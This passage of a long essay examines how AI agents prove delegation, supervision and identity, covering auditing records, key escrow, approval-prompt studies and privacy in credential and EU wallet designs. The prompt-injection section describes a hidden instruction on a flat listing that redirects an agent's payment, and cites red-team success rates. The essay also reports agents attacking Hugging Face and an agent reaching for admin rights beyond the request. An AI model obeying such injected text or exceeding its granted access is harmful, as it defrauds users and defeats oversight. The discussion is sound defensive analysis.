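To prevent linking across services, the agent could prove in zero knowledge that it holds a valid, unrevoked attestation, and send each service the principal's identity encrypted with fresh randomness. This would achieve Zagarella's stated aim much better, but the draft would have to change because it requires every verifier to find and inspect the attestation itself.

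### AUDIT and records of what agents did

Knowing the principal's name is of limited use without evidence of what their agent did. Zagarella offers the attestation as an input to AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability), a proposed IETF effort. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's agent. Ordinary logs may record the purchase but not which of the three agents went wrong.

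The architecture has four types of record. In the case of Ana's £1,500 payment, they might contain the following:

| Type of record | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, replies and approvals | Ana asks for a deposit of up to £300 |
| Delegation | Authority passed from one party to another | Her agent lets a payment agent pay the landlord, but omits the limit |
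| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do | The payment agent's permission begins, and later expires |
| Action | What happened when an agent used a service | The bank sends £1,500 |

A shared identifier links the four, so an auditor could see that the limit disappeared at the handover. Each party records its own part, so the bank would log the request it received even if the agent claimed to have sent something else. This matters because Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that the agent can't be trusted.

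The proposal includes two optional safeguards for the records. Attestation provides evidence of which software produced a record and how it was configured. A transparency log serves the same purpose for these records as Nelson's log does for delegation receipts. Neither safeguard helps if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude. The system is meant for investigations after the fact, so it wouldn't have stopped the payment.

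The shared identifier has the same privacy problem as Zagarella's attestation, but Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it lets others correlate a user's activity across services. They suggest giving each service a different identifier or encrypting the identifier so that only particular auditors can read it. They also suggest logging a hash of a conversation instead of its text, and replacing the list of earlier participants with an opaque label when a task leaves an organisation. Even then, a log entry reveals that something happened at a particular time.

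Records of a person's instructions to an agent can reveal more than their browsing history. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) compares a record of someone's visits to several airline websites with their instructions to an agent, which might ask for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Flanagan also points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it.

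The IETF has been slow to take up the work. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked in May for a "birds of a feather" session, a meeting at which participants discuss whether to start a working group. One participant had already complained that the work overlapped considerably with existing groups, according to the IETF's *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. The IETF declined the request on 6 July without publishing a reason in its record. It had, however, approved several other requests about agents, according to its *BOF Requests*.

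AUDIT had a session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions and set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter. As of early December 2026, the IETF does not appear to have announced whether it will form a working group.

### The objection from key escrow

Security researchers have argued for more than 30 years about whether to build official access into systems that keep secrets. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while two federal agencies each held half of every chip's key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. This is called key escrow, and governed disclosure is a form of it in which the key reveals names.

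Critics made their case most fully in two reports by groups of leading cryptographers, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* in 1997 and *Keys Under Doormats* in 2015. They argued that a means of access for investigators is also a target for thieves and corrupt insiders, that it introduces more flaws by making systems more complicated, and that once one government can demand access, others will ask for the same.

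Later events support the first of these arguments. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the lawful wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024, US officials said hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies and copied some of the information police had requested under court orders.

The Clipper chip's key escrow was also easy to evade. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could forge the data investigators needed to identify which key to request. Only a 16-bit checksum protected this data, so a computer could find a working forgery by trying tens of thousands of values. Criminals could have kept the strong encryption and avoided the escrow.

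Governed disclosure has a similar weakness, even with perfect cryptography. A fraudster using someone else's credential sends the landlord a valid ciphertext containing that person's identity. The trustees can follow every rule and still expose someone who sold a registration for $20 or whose key was stolen. Police might get a useful lead from that person, but the system would most reliably expose people who had used their own credentials honestly.

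Unlike anonymous tokens, this scheme also leaves each service with an encrypted copy of its visitor's identity, which the service can keep indefinitely. A large quantum computer could calculate $x$ from $Y$ and open every ciphertext without the trustees' help. The Privacy Pass group stopped work on ARC because of the same kind of risk, but in this scheme the attacker would get a name as well as a link between visits. Designers could switch to encryption meant to resist quantum computers, though the accompanying proofs would generally be larger.

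Defenders can fairly say that revealing who made one agreement intrudes less than decrypting a person's calls. The difference shrinks if the service has kept a record of the conversation. At a clinic, for example, adding a name to that record reveals a patient's medical history.

### Can better rules answer the objection?

The usual safeguard is to split the power to identify a principal among several trustees. The Clipper chip also split its keys, but two agencies of the same government held the halves, and many critics feared that government. Trustees in different countries would be harder to compel or corrupt together. They would also be slower, and a landlord owed £500 may not be willing to pursue a claim through three legal systems.

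Another reply is to have the trustees refuse any opening until the request appears in a public log, with its date and legal basis but without Ana's name. If officials began making thousands of requests a year, everyone could see that in the log. Three dishonest trustees could still use their shares in private and publish nothing, and a secrecy order might prevent honest ones from publishing. The log therefore protects better against the gradual expansion of a lawful system than against a conspiracy.

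Narrow triggers limit what the trustees may consider. Ana's agent could attach a condition to the ciphertext, such as a court judgment for more than £500 obtained within six months, and bind it in so that the landlord couldn't change it later. The trustees would still have to interpret the condition honestly, and a new law could order them to ignore it. To guard against this, they could create a new key every month and destroy each old one when the time for claims had passed, so that no court could compel them to use it after that. I think this is the most valuable safeguard because it also limits what a thief can steal, although it doesn't protect against quantum computers.

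For some offences, mathematics can replace the trustees. Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor proposed electronic cash in 1988 that kept a buyer anonymous unless they spent the same coin twice. One way to get this effect is to have the agent calculate

$$y = id + a\,c \bmod q$$

each time it uses a token. Here $id$ is the holder's identity, $a$ is a secret random number fixed for that token, $q$ is a large prime, and $c$ is a new number chosen by the site. One use gives one point on a line, which is consistent with every possible identity. A second use gives another point on the same line, and anyone with both points can calculate $id$. No court or hacker can get the name from a single use.

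This works only for rules that software can state exactly, such as "use this once", so it can't recognise a fraudulent lease. It also punishes accidents. If Ana restored her agent from a backup and the agent accidentally reused a token, the reuse would reveal her name. When a site can check a nullifier immediately, it makes more sense to refuse the second use and leave her anonymous.

Ana has little reason to accept the risks of escrow for her errands. Her bank and pharmacy already know who she is, the clinic can rely on limits and perhaps a small deposit, and the landlord will need her name for the lease anyway. Governed disclosure is easier to justify when strangers make large commitments to each other under pseudonyms and neither can afford a deposit that would cover the loss.

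## Does the proof show that anyone is supervising?

Suppose Ana signs a mandate for her agent at eight in the morning and then boards a nine-hour flight with no internet connection. At three in the afternoon the agent is still writing to landlords, and its signatures are all valid. A landlord who checks them can tell that Ana authorised the agent, but not that she is offline and couldn't stop it from sending him £1,500.

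A credential records a past event, such as a signature or an iris scan, whereas supervision is ongoing and involves following the agent's work, correcting it, and stopping the agent if necessary. Ana may be liable for the agent whether or not she watches it, but her liability helps the landlord only after something has gone wrong, while supervision might prevent the problem.

Knowing which company runs an agent doesn't show that anyone is supervising it either. OpenAI's agents began attacking the AI company Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, according to METR's outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not connect the attack to its agents until 20 July.

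### Evidence an agent could offer

An agent could offer at least four kinds of evidence that someone is supervising it. This table lists them from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it shows | Cost in time | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dated delegation | Someone with Ana's key granted authority that morning | One signature, and a minute or two to read the terms | The date, and any identifiers in the mandate |
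| A recent presence check | A person was at Ana's device a few minutes ago | A few seconds each time, plus the interruption | When she is awake and available, and perhaps biometric data |
| Approval of one action | Someone agreed to that action | Several seconds per action | Whoever handles the approvals may see every action |
| A record of intervention | Someone noticed what the agent was doing and changed it | All the time spent watching | What she asked for, and what she objected to |

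A presence check can be as simple as a fingerprint. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents. If the phone compares the fingerprint itself and sends only a signature, the service receives no biometric data, but the signature still reveals when Ana was present. A check every ten minutes over an eight-hour day would interrupt her 48 times, and anyone who kept the results could see when she took breaks, such as lunch.

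Presence is also weak evidence by itself, because Ana might be at her phone for some other reason. Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean*, argues that a biometric check must also link a deliberate approval to a specific action. Her phone could do this by displaying the payee and the amount, waiting for her fingerprint, and then signing

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(H(a), n, t)$$

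where $H(a)$ is a hash of the action, $n$ is a one-time number from the bank and $t$ is the time. If the agent then changes £300 to £1,500, the hash no longer matches and the bank refuses the payment. The agent must not control the screen, or it could show Ana one amount and submit another. Even with an honest screen, the signature shows that her finger touched the sensor, not that she read the amount.

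A record of intervention is stronger evidence of supervision, because it is hard to correct an agent without noticing what it is doing. But the lack of a record is only weak evidence that nobody is supervising. Suppose an errand has five stages, and an attentive user has an independent 9 per cent chance of interrupting at each. She will leave no record on $0.91^5$, or about 62 per cent, of her errands. A service that required interventions would turn away people whose agents had made no mistakes, and some of them would soon install software that paused their agents at random to create a record.

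### How closely people watch

The 9 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed millions of interactions, many of them with its programming agent, Claude Code. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

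Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience, from approving each action to intervening when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption rates can't be used to tell which method catches more mistakes, because a new user who refuses a command at the prompt has no need to interrupt. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. In 17 per cent of them Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had already received enough help.

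Anthropic also studied tool calls (individual actions such as running code or sending a message) made by agents that its customers had built. It estimated that 73 per cent had a human involved in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for the most complex, so people seem to be less involved where mistakes are harder to spot. Claude classified the calls from limited context, and some customers may review the work later without Anthropic seeing it.

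Approval prompts seem to get little attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of them but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Most commands are routine, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. Still, a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

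On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making automated review the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans. A classifier examines each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Cursor, which makes a competing programming tool, says that only about 7 per cent of chats in its automatic mode interrupt the user. Programmers are the heaviest users of agents, so if a website required a person to approve every action, its most experienced visitors would have to resume a practice they had largely given up.

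### Do approvers catch mistakes?

Before changing the default, Anthropic paid for an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers answered permission prompts while working on a programming task. Partway through, the organisers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

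The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It missed six that the testers had caught, so adding human review would have brought the total to 943 and raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. The testers were not protecting their own work, which probably made them less careful, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to want its automated system to do better. Even so, these two factors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

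Ordinary users did better with everyday tasks in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. One group reviewed every action. Another reviewed only those that an AI model had declined to approve. A third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

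| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants who had to approve or reject every action took about eight seconds each time and still approved four in ten of the unrequested ones. The automated reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who approved 46 per cent of them.

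The standing rules did worst because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", and when the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two times in three. Yan found that they approved each of the seven unrequested actions more often than the other groups did. It isn't clear why, but they may have assumed that the rules they had written already ruled out anything dangerous. Yan also recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

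Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Thirty of the 34 people who reviewed every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Participants also risked no real money or data. The experiment is better evidence that people will extend an agent's authority when it asks than that they can't recognise harm.

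Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people notice mistakes in finished work. They gave 36 people programming tasks and an AI agent to do them. In some tasks the agent's code passed the basic checks but contained a hidden fault. For example, one program that added up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases.

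The people who missed faults had usually tried to find them. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but often they only repeated the supplied example or asked the agent whether its code was correct. They produced evidence that could have exposed the fault in only 35 cases, and they misread it in five of those. To find the refund mistake, they could have entered a charge and an equal refund and seen that the balance wasn't zero. In 79 per cent of the cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence four or five out of five. If a service had asked them to sign a statement that they had reviewed the work, most would have signed it honestly.

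A clearer display may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) say in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that the usual display, a list of steps with summaries, creates "an illusion of accountability". They designed one that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people used it and found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a modest improvement.

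The timing of a check matters too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch errors by reviewing outputs alone, so they need to supervise agents while they run. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, a 20-step errand has about a one-in-three chance of containing a mistake ($1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$). Ana may have to undo most of the errand if she checks only at the end, but checking after every step may take as much effort as doing the errand herself. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) therefore bases the schedule of checks on the agent's accuracy and on how long it takes to check, diagnose and redo the work.

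A service that instead demanded gaze or heart data as proof of attention would collect something very personal and learn almost nothing about supervision. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded where participants looked, using smart glasses, and measured their heart activity and breathing with a watch. None of these signals reliably distinguished people who fixed a fault from people who missed it. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the faults they fixed and 5.8 on the ones they missed, and they spent more of their time not typing when they fixed the fault. But someone who left their laptop open and walked away would produce the same pattern.

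### Why a hijacked agent's credential still works

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Suppose a fraudster lists a flat online and includes an instruction, invisible to people, for AI agents to send the deposit to a different account. Ana's agent reads the page and obeys, signing the payment request with its usual key and attaching her mandate.

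The bank finds nothing wrong. The mandate is genuine and unexpired, the key is the one Ana named, and the £300 is within her limit. If the bank also asks for an operator's signature or a personhood credential, the agent can supply those too. The attacker changed what the agent was trying to do, without stealing its keys or forging anything. The mandate still limits the loss to £300, and a list of approved payees would have prevented the loss.

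Agents are getting better at resisting such attacks. Anthropic commissioned a test by Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With automated review, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three current Claude models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 per cent succeeded with automated review and 19.03 per cent with full access. However, the testers designed the attacks to work on an older Claude model, and real attackers could adapt theirs to the current ones.

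In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that automated review is better than constant prompts but doubts that it can stop every injection. In one example, the instructions for a piece of software tell the agent to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests. This looks like routine setup, and a person would probably approve it too, but the helper program steals the user's data. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm if someone misled the agent.

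### What an execution trace adds

The company that hosts an agent can also interfere with it, for example by swapping the AI model for a cheaper one or editing its answers. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this with "verifiable execution traces". An Agent Identity Document lists the agent's model and tools and how to check each one. The agent supplies proof that a particular output came from that configuration.

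For a model that runs on another company's servers, the proof works like this:

1. The host opens an encrypted connection to the model's provider, with a third party called a notary taking part in the encryption.
2. The host sends the agent's request and receives the answer. The notary can't read either of them.
3. The notary signs a cryptographic commitment to the conversation.
4. The host shows the verifier the relevant parts and keeps secrets, such as passwords, hidden.
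5. The verifier checks the notary's signature and confirms that the host built the request in the way the identity document describes.

The first message typically takes 15 to 80 per cent longer than without the proof. Later messages include the whole conversation so far, and by the 32nd message the delay is roughly two to seven times the normal response time. A demonstration agent that traded digital assets took 5.8 seconds per decision, which is fine for an occasional trade but would be tiresome in a long negotiation.

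This could help with a weakness in Delegation Receipts, where a dishonest operator can hash one set of instructions and give the model another. But Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can still choose which outputs to reveal or present an old one as new. They also assume the model's provider is honest.

A trace would not expose the fraudulent flat listing either. The agent fetched that page and the declared model responded to it, so the proof would be valid. A trace also does not show who was watching. It could include a message from an approval service that Ana had agreed to the payment, but that would prove only that the service sent the message. Traces are useful evidence of what ran, and they would help an investigator rule out tampering by the host.

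### Limits on the action itself

A credential shows little about supervision, so a service might do better to limit the damage an unsupervised agent can do. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, recommends spending caps, a fresh "are you sure?" before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo the result.

The best argument for this approach is that many agents will present no evidence. An agent in Ana's own browser sends the same cookies and device signals as Ana, so it looks like an ordinary logged-in customer. Loosemore says that a valid session is evidence of control over the account, not proof that a human performed the action. A credential scheme covers only the agents that present credentials, which abusers have good reason not to do, whereas a spending cap applies to everyone, including a human using a stolen password.

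Limits also work when the credentials are perfect and the agent is not. As Loosemore puts it, "A well-behaved agent stays within its permission anyway. A hijacked one won't." If Ana's bank caps her agent at $C$ pounds a day and she takes $d$ days to notice a problem, she can lose at most

$$C \times d$$

whatever the cause. At £300 a day and two days, that is £600. If the bank also holds each payment to a new recipient for 24 hours, she can land, read the receipt and cancel the £1,500 before it leaves her account. The hold turns a task that required constant attention into one she can do once a day, and nobody has to monitor her while she does it.

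The right to undo moves some of the risk to the landlord, who has to keep the flat off the market for a day without knowing whether the deposit will arrive. Some harms can't be undone, even with a receipt, such as the agent telling a landlord about Ana's medical condition. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible, but that category included sending an email to a customer, and a personal agent does that kind of thing all day.

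Fresh confirmation relies on human approvers, and those in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. A service should therefore ask for confirmation rarely, and when the answer matters. The request also has to reach Ana through a channel her agent doesn't control. If the bank emails her a link and the agent manages her inbox, the agent can click it.

Caps on individual accounts do little to limit the total number of requests. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400 per cent after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Each objection may have been legitimate and within any sensible cap, but the municipality still had to answer them all. Loosemore concedes that the briefing's advice won't deal with all of this, and is unsure whether methods from payments will carry over to benefits, health and housing.

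Loosemore's briefing still recommends checking the operator's signature and the person's permission whenever they are available. A service can combine the two approaches by setting low limits for everyone and raising them for agents with better evidence. For example, a visitor with no credential might be able to reserve a viewing, while one with Ana's signed mandate could pay the £300.

### Does intent matter more than identity?

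Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, makes the related criticism that the identity systems now being built for agents will show a website who is making a request, but not whether to grant it. The same agent, with the same credential, could book one appointment for Ana or fill the clinic's calendar with false ones. The fraudulent flat listing is a better example, since the agent's identity was correct throughout and only its aim had changed.

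Automated review partly checks intent, because it compares an action with what the user asked for. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The automated review blocked the action because it didn't match the request. A credential check would not have caught the problem, since the person and the agent were both who they appeared to be.

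The reviewer could do this because it had seen the original request. The clinic hasn't, so it would have to ask the agent why it wants the appointment, and a hijacked agent could lie. An honest agent could reveal more than the clinic needs to know. It makes more sense to check intent on her side, where her instructions already are, and let the clinic judge what it can see for itself, such as how many appointments the agent is trying to book.

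Even a reliable check on intent wouldn't tell a defrauded landlord whom to sue.

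## When does attestation become surveillance?

Whenever a service asks Ana's agent for more evidence, such as a name, a fingerprint check or a signed approval, the request adds to the record of what she does. A scheme becomes surveillance once somebody can link her errands across time or sites, or can learn her name without a specific, authorised reason. To test a scheme, one can ask what the issuer, the verifiers, the agent's platform and a later investigator would each know alone, and what they would know if they combined their records.

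The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU privacy regulator, applies a similar test to digital identity wallets, which are apps that store a person's credentials. In *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025), the EDPS asks whether verifiers, issuers or the body that keeps the list of cancelled credentials can link a user's transactions, and whether issuers and verifiers can do so together. With an AI agent, the agent's platform is another party that might be able to link them.

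Extra records never make linking harder, so there is no need to check every combination of these parties. If all of them together can't link two errands, no smaller group can. If they can, the size of the smallest group that can do it matters.

### Five errands under four designs

Ana's five errands make ten pairs. How many of those pairs somebody can join depends on what her agent shows each site:

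- **Named delegation:** a mandate signed in Ana's name.
- **One pseudonym for all sites:** a mandate with a fixed label, such as "visitor 8841".
- **One pseudonym per site:** a different label for each site, which her software derives from a secret.
- **Unlinkable credentials:** a fresh proof each time, with no label.

The table below assumes that the agent runs on its platform's servers and that verifiers don't contact the issuer. In the last two designs, the agent also uses a new signing key at each site. The bank and the pharmacy learn Ana's name in every design, because they need it.

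| Design | One site, from repeat visits | The five sites together | The issuer and all five sites | The agent's platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named delegation | Can join them | All five errands | All five | All five |
| One pseudonym for all sites | Can join them | All five | All five | All five |
| One pseudonym per site | Can join them | Bank and pharmacy only | Bank and pharmacy only, unless the issuer knows the pseudonyms | All five |
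| Unlinkable credentials | Only the bank and the pharmacy can | Bank and pharmacy only | Bank and pharmacy only | All five |

Using one pseudonym on every site protects a person little better than using their name. Suppose Ana is visitor 8841 at her bank and on four other sites. The bank knows who she is, so if it shares or leaks the link between her name and that number, the other sites can add her name to their records.

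The last two designs both reduce the ten pairs to one, but a pseudonym for each site still lets that site link repeat visits, which may be unwelcome at a clinic that treats addiction. And if the issuer assigns the pseudonyms, it can work with the sites to join all ten pairs.

Credentials can't hide what Ana tells a site herself. Her job application will probably include a CV with her name on it, which raises the number of pairs from one to three. Once she has arrived at the clinic and signed a lease, all five organisations will know her name. The better designs still help with enquiries that lead nowhere. If her agent writes to 20 landlords and she rents from one, the other 19 need never learn who she is.

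An investigator can get records through a court order or a stolen database, even years later, without persuading anyone to collude. If Ana used unlinkable credentials, the clinic's log of tokens contains only random numbers, but the platform's log may still contain her instruction to book the appointment. All four designs give much the same result when an investigator can get the platform's records. Ana's main protection is then for the platform to have already deleted them.

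### What a delegation reveals

Ana may give reasons in her instructions to her agent that others could only guess from her browsing history. Flanagan, writing after the IETF's November meeting, adds that such instructions can show which decisions a person is willing to hand over.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to find a ground-floor flat within a mile of a kidney clinic, with a deposit of up to £300, before her notice period ends on the 30th. Her visits to property sites would show only that she was looking for a flat in that area, but the instruction also suggests she is ill, short of money and about to leave her job. If she lets the agent accept any suitable lease without asking her, a landlord could infer she is in a hurry and hold out for a higher rent.

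Even using an agent can reveal something about a person. Flanagan mentions people who need help with websites because of a disability. On a site where few others used agents, an "agent" label might be a clue to the disability.

Flanagan gives examples rather than measurements, and acknowledges that trackers and data brokers already infer a lot from ordinary browsing, but those inferences can be wrong, and a signed chain of delegation would make many of them certain. A service can identify software as an agent without identifying its user, but Flanagan worries that the information exchanged to establish trust could let services link a person's activities.

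One remedy is to give each party only the part of the mandate it has to enforce. The bank needs the £300 limit, and the landlord needs to know that the payment is authorised. Neither needs to know about the kidney clinic. The drawback is that if something goes wrong, an auditor will have to ask several parties for their parts of the mandate.

Flanagan also separates the reasons for identifying an agent, including liability, security and better service, and adds, "You may not even need to identify it." Sites have commercial reasons to identify agents too. An agent that compares prices and buys without seeing ads threatens some sites' income, so they may be tempted to collect more about the customer than the purchase requires.

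### Leaks that cryptography doesn't close

The platform that runs the agent is the most serious privacy risk, because it can see every errand whatever credentials Ana uses. She could run the agent on her own computer, but a home computer can't run the largest models. Many local agents also send what they see to a remote model, as Perplexity's Comet did with screenshots. A platform could instead process her tasks in protected hardware that its staff can't read. Ana would then have to trust the hardware's maker, and the platform would find it harder to notice customers using its agents for fraud. Deleting logs quickly is cheaper, but it destroys evidence she might need in a dispute, and she can't easily confirm that the platform has done it.

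Running the agent at home creates a different problem, because the clinic and the landlord then see the same network address. A relay or VPN would hide it, but connections would be slower and some sites distrust shared addresses. An agent in a data centre needs a relay less, since it may share its address with thousands of other customers. Ana may therefore have to choose between hiding her errands from the platform and hiding her address from the sites.

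Timing can connect a token to the person who requested it. If an issuer gives out $\lambda$ tokens a second and agents spend them within $w$ seconds, the issuer and a site that compare clocks can narrow the field to about

$$\lambda w$$

people. At one token a second and a two-second delay, that is two people. If agents collected tokens in advance and spent them at random times over the next hour, it would be about 3,600. The agent would have to keep a stock of tokens, some of which might expire or be stolen.

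Sites can also use timing to recognise agents. Akamai, which sells bot detection, reports that agent sessions often have gaps of two to three seconds between mouse movements while the agent "thinks". Akamai's model sometimes misclassifies people as agents when they open a page, click one link and leave. The gaps are evidence that timing can help distinguish software from people, but not that it can distinguish Ana's agent from another customer's.

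A live status check reveals to the issuer where and when Ana uses her credential. Verifiers can avoid this by downloading the whole list of cancelled credentials instead. At one bit each, a list covering 10 million credentials takes 1.25 megabytes. But if the clinic downloads it once a day, a stolen credential may keep working there for up to a day after it is cancelled.

The list can also create a new identifier. Each credential normally has to include its entry number so the verifier can check the list, and two sites that see the same number know they have met the same person. Giving every copy of a credential its own entry avoids this but makes the list longer. The EDPS describes another approach, in which credentials expire very soon and the wallet proves in zero knowledge that the credential hasn't expired. The wallet then has to contact the issuer more often, so the issuer learns when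 the wallet is active, though not where Ana uses it.

Permanent public registries become more dangerous with time. If a shop leaks Ana's name together with her AgentBook identifier in 2030, anyone can link her to years of earlier entries, which nobody can delete.

Publishing hashes may not help if the contents are easy to guess. A mandate that contained only one of five purposes, a limit in whole pounds up to £1,000 and a date in a given year would have

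$$5 \times 1{,}000 \times 365 = 1{,}825{,}000$$

possible versions, which a laptop could hash in seconds. Adding a long random number to each mandate before hashing it prevents this, but Ana has to keep the number to prove what the entry contained. A private log that deletes old entries would protect her better, though outsiders would have to trust its operator not to alter it.

Small anonymity sets can undo even a perfect proof. Suppose 100,000 people hold the same credential. The clinic asks for proof that the visitor lives in a particular town, is aged 30 to 34 and doesn't pay for prescriptions. If 2 per cent, 8 per cent and 10 per cent of holders meet these conditions, and the conditions are independent, the number left is

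$$100{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.08 \times 0.10 = 16$$

The remedy is to ask for fewer or broader facts. The clinic might ask only for Ana's town and check the rest when she arrives, but it would then reserve time for some patients who turn out to be ineligible.

### The European wallet's promises

The largest public case is the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app for identity documents and other credentials. An EU regulation, amended in 2024, requires every member state to offer a free wallet, although nobody has to use it. Public services must accept it when they require electronic identification, and very large online platforms must accept it when they require users to log in. Banks and other large companies that have to use strong authentication must also accept it.

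The EU's privacy rules for the wallet are strong on paper. Once a credential has been issued, neither the issuer nor anyone else may obtain data that lets them track or link the user's transactions, unless the user explicitly authorises it. Where a service doesn't need to identify the user, the wallet's technical framework must support techniques that ensure unlinkability. Verifiers also can't refuse a pseudonym unless the law requires identification, and they must register the data they intend to request.

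The technical standards chosen for the first wallets don't fully provide this. They let Ana reveal one fact, such as her age, and hide the rest of her credential. But her wallet also sends the issuer's signature and a set of hashes, which are the same every time she presents that credential. If two sites receive the same signature, they can tell they are dealing with the same person, even if neither has her name.

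For now, the wallets' designers rely on issuing credentials in batches and using each one once. This stops the sites from matching signatures, but a dishonest issuer can still keep a list of the signatures it gave Ana and compare them with the sites' records, as Bormann and Lehmann (2026) explain in *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets*. Batches also create work for issuers and wallets. If 10 million people each used ten credentials a day, issuers would have to sign 100 million a day, and wallets would have to manage the same number of keys.

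Cryptographers and civil society groups criticised the regulation's privacy requirements while lawmakers were debating them, and later criticised the technical rules for not meeting those requirements. Many favour anonymous credentials based on zero-knowledge proofs, which researchers have studied for about 25 years. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the European Commission reportedly held back from adopting them because current phones are limited, the technology is immature and standards are lacking.

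The phone problem is specific. To prevent copying, the wallet has to tie each high-security credential to a key in protected hardware. Bormann and Lehmann say the secure chips in phones support only one type of signature, ECDSA, which is awkward to use in a zero-knowledge proof. They give rough estimates for several ways round this:

| Issuer's signature | Phone's signature | Time | Size of proof | Main consideration |
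|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBS | A type suited to such proofs | 10 ms | 1 kB | Simplest, but phones' secure chips don't support it |
| BBS | ECDSA | 400 ms | 1.5 to 175 kB | Works with existing phones, but issuers must change |
| ECDSA | ECDSA | 400 ms | 300 kB | Issuers can keep their present signatures |

Ana would probably tolerate a 400-millisecond delay when opening an account. The two ECDSA phone options are under consideration for a second version of the wallet, and the European standards body ETSI is working on standards for them. Neither option protects against forgery by a future quantum computer, but Bormann and Lehmann say that such a computer could not undo the privacy of earlier proofs.

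The EDPS would prefer full privacy protection from the start, even if it delays the wallet. Failing that, it wants a design that can add zero-knowledge proofs smoothly as soon as possible. I think waiting is justified, because once thousands of verifiers have installed software for the first format, many will have little reason to pay for a second.

Privacy also depends on what verifiers ask for. As of December 2025, each member state could decide whether a verifier's request had to show the wallet what data the verifier had registered to receive. Without that information, the wallet can't easily detect a verifier that asks for too much. Germany's interior ministry (BMI) has proposed letting the wallet enforce the registered limits.

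### What Europe has deployed

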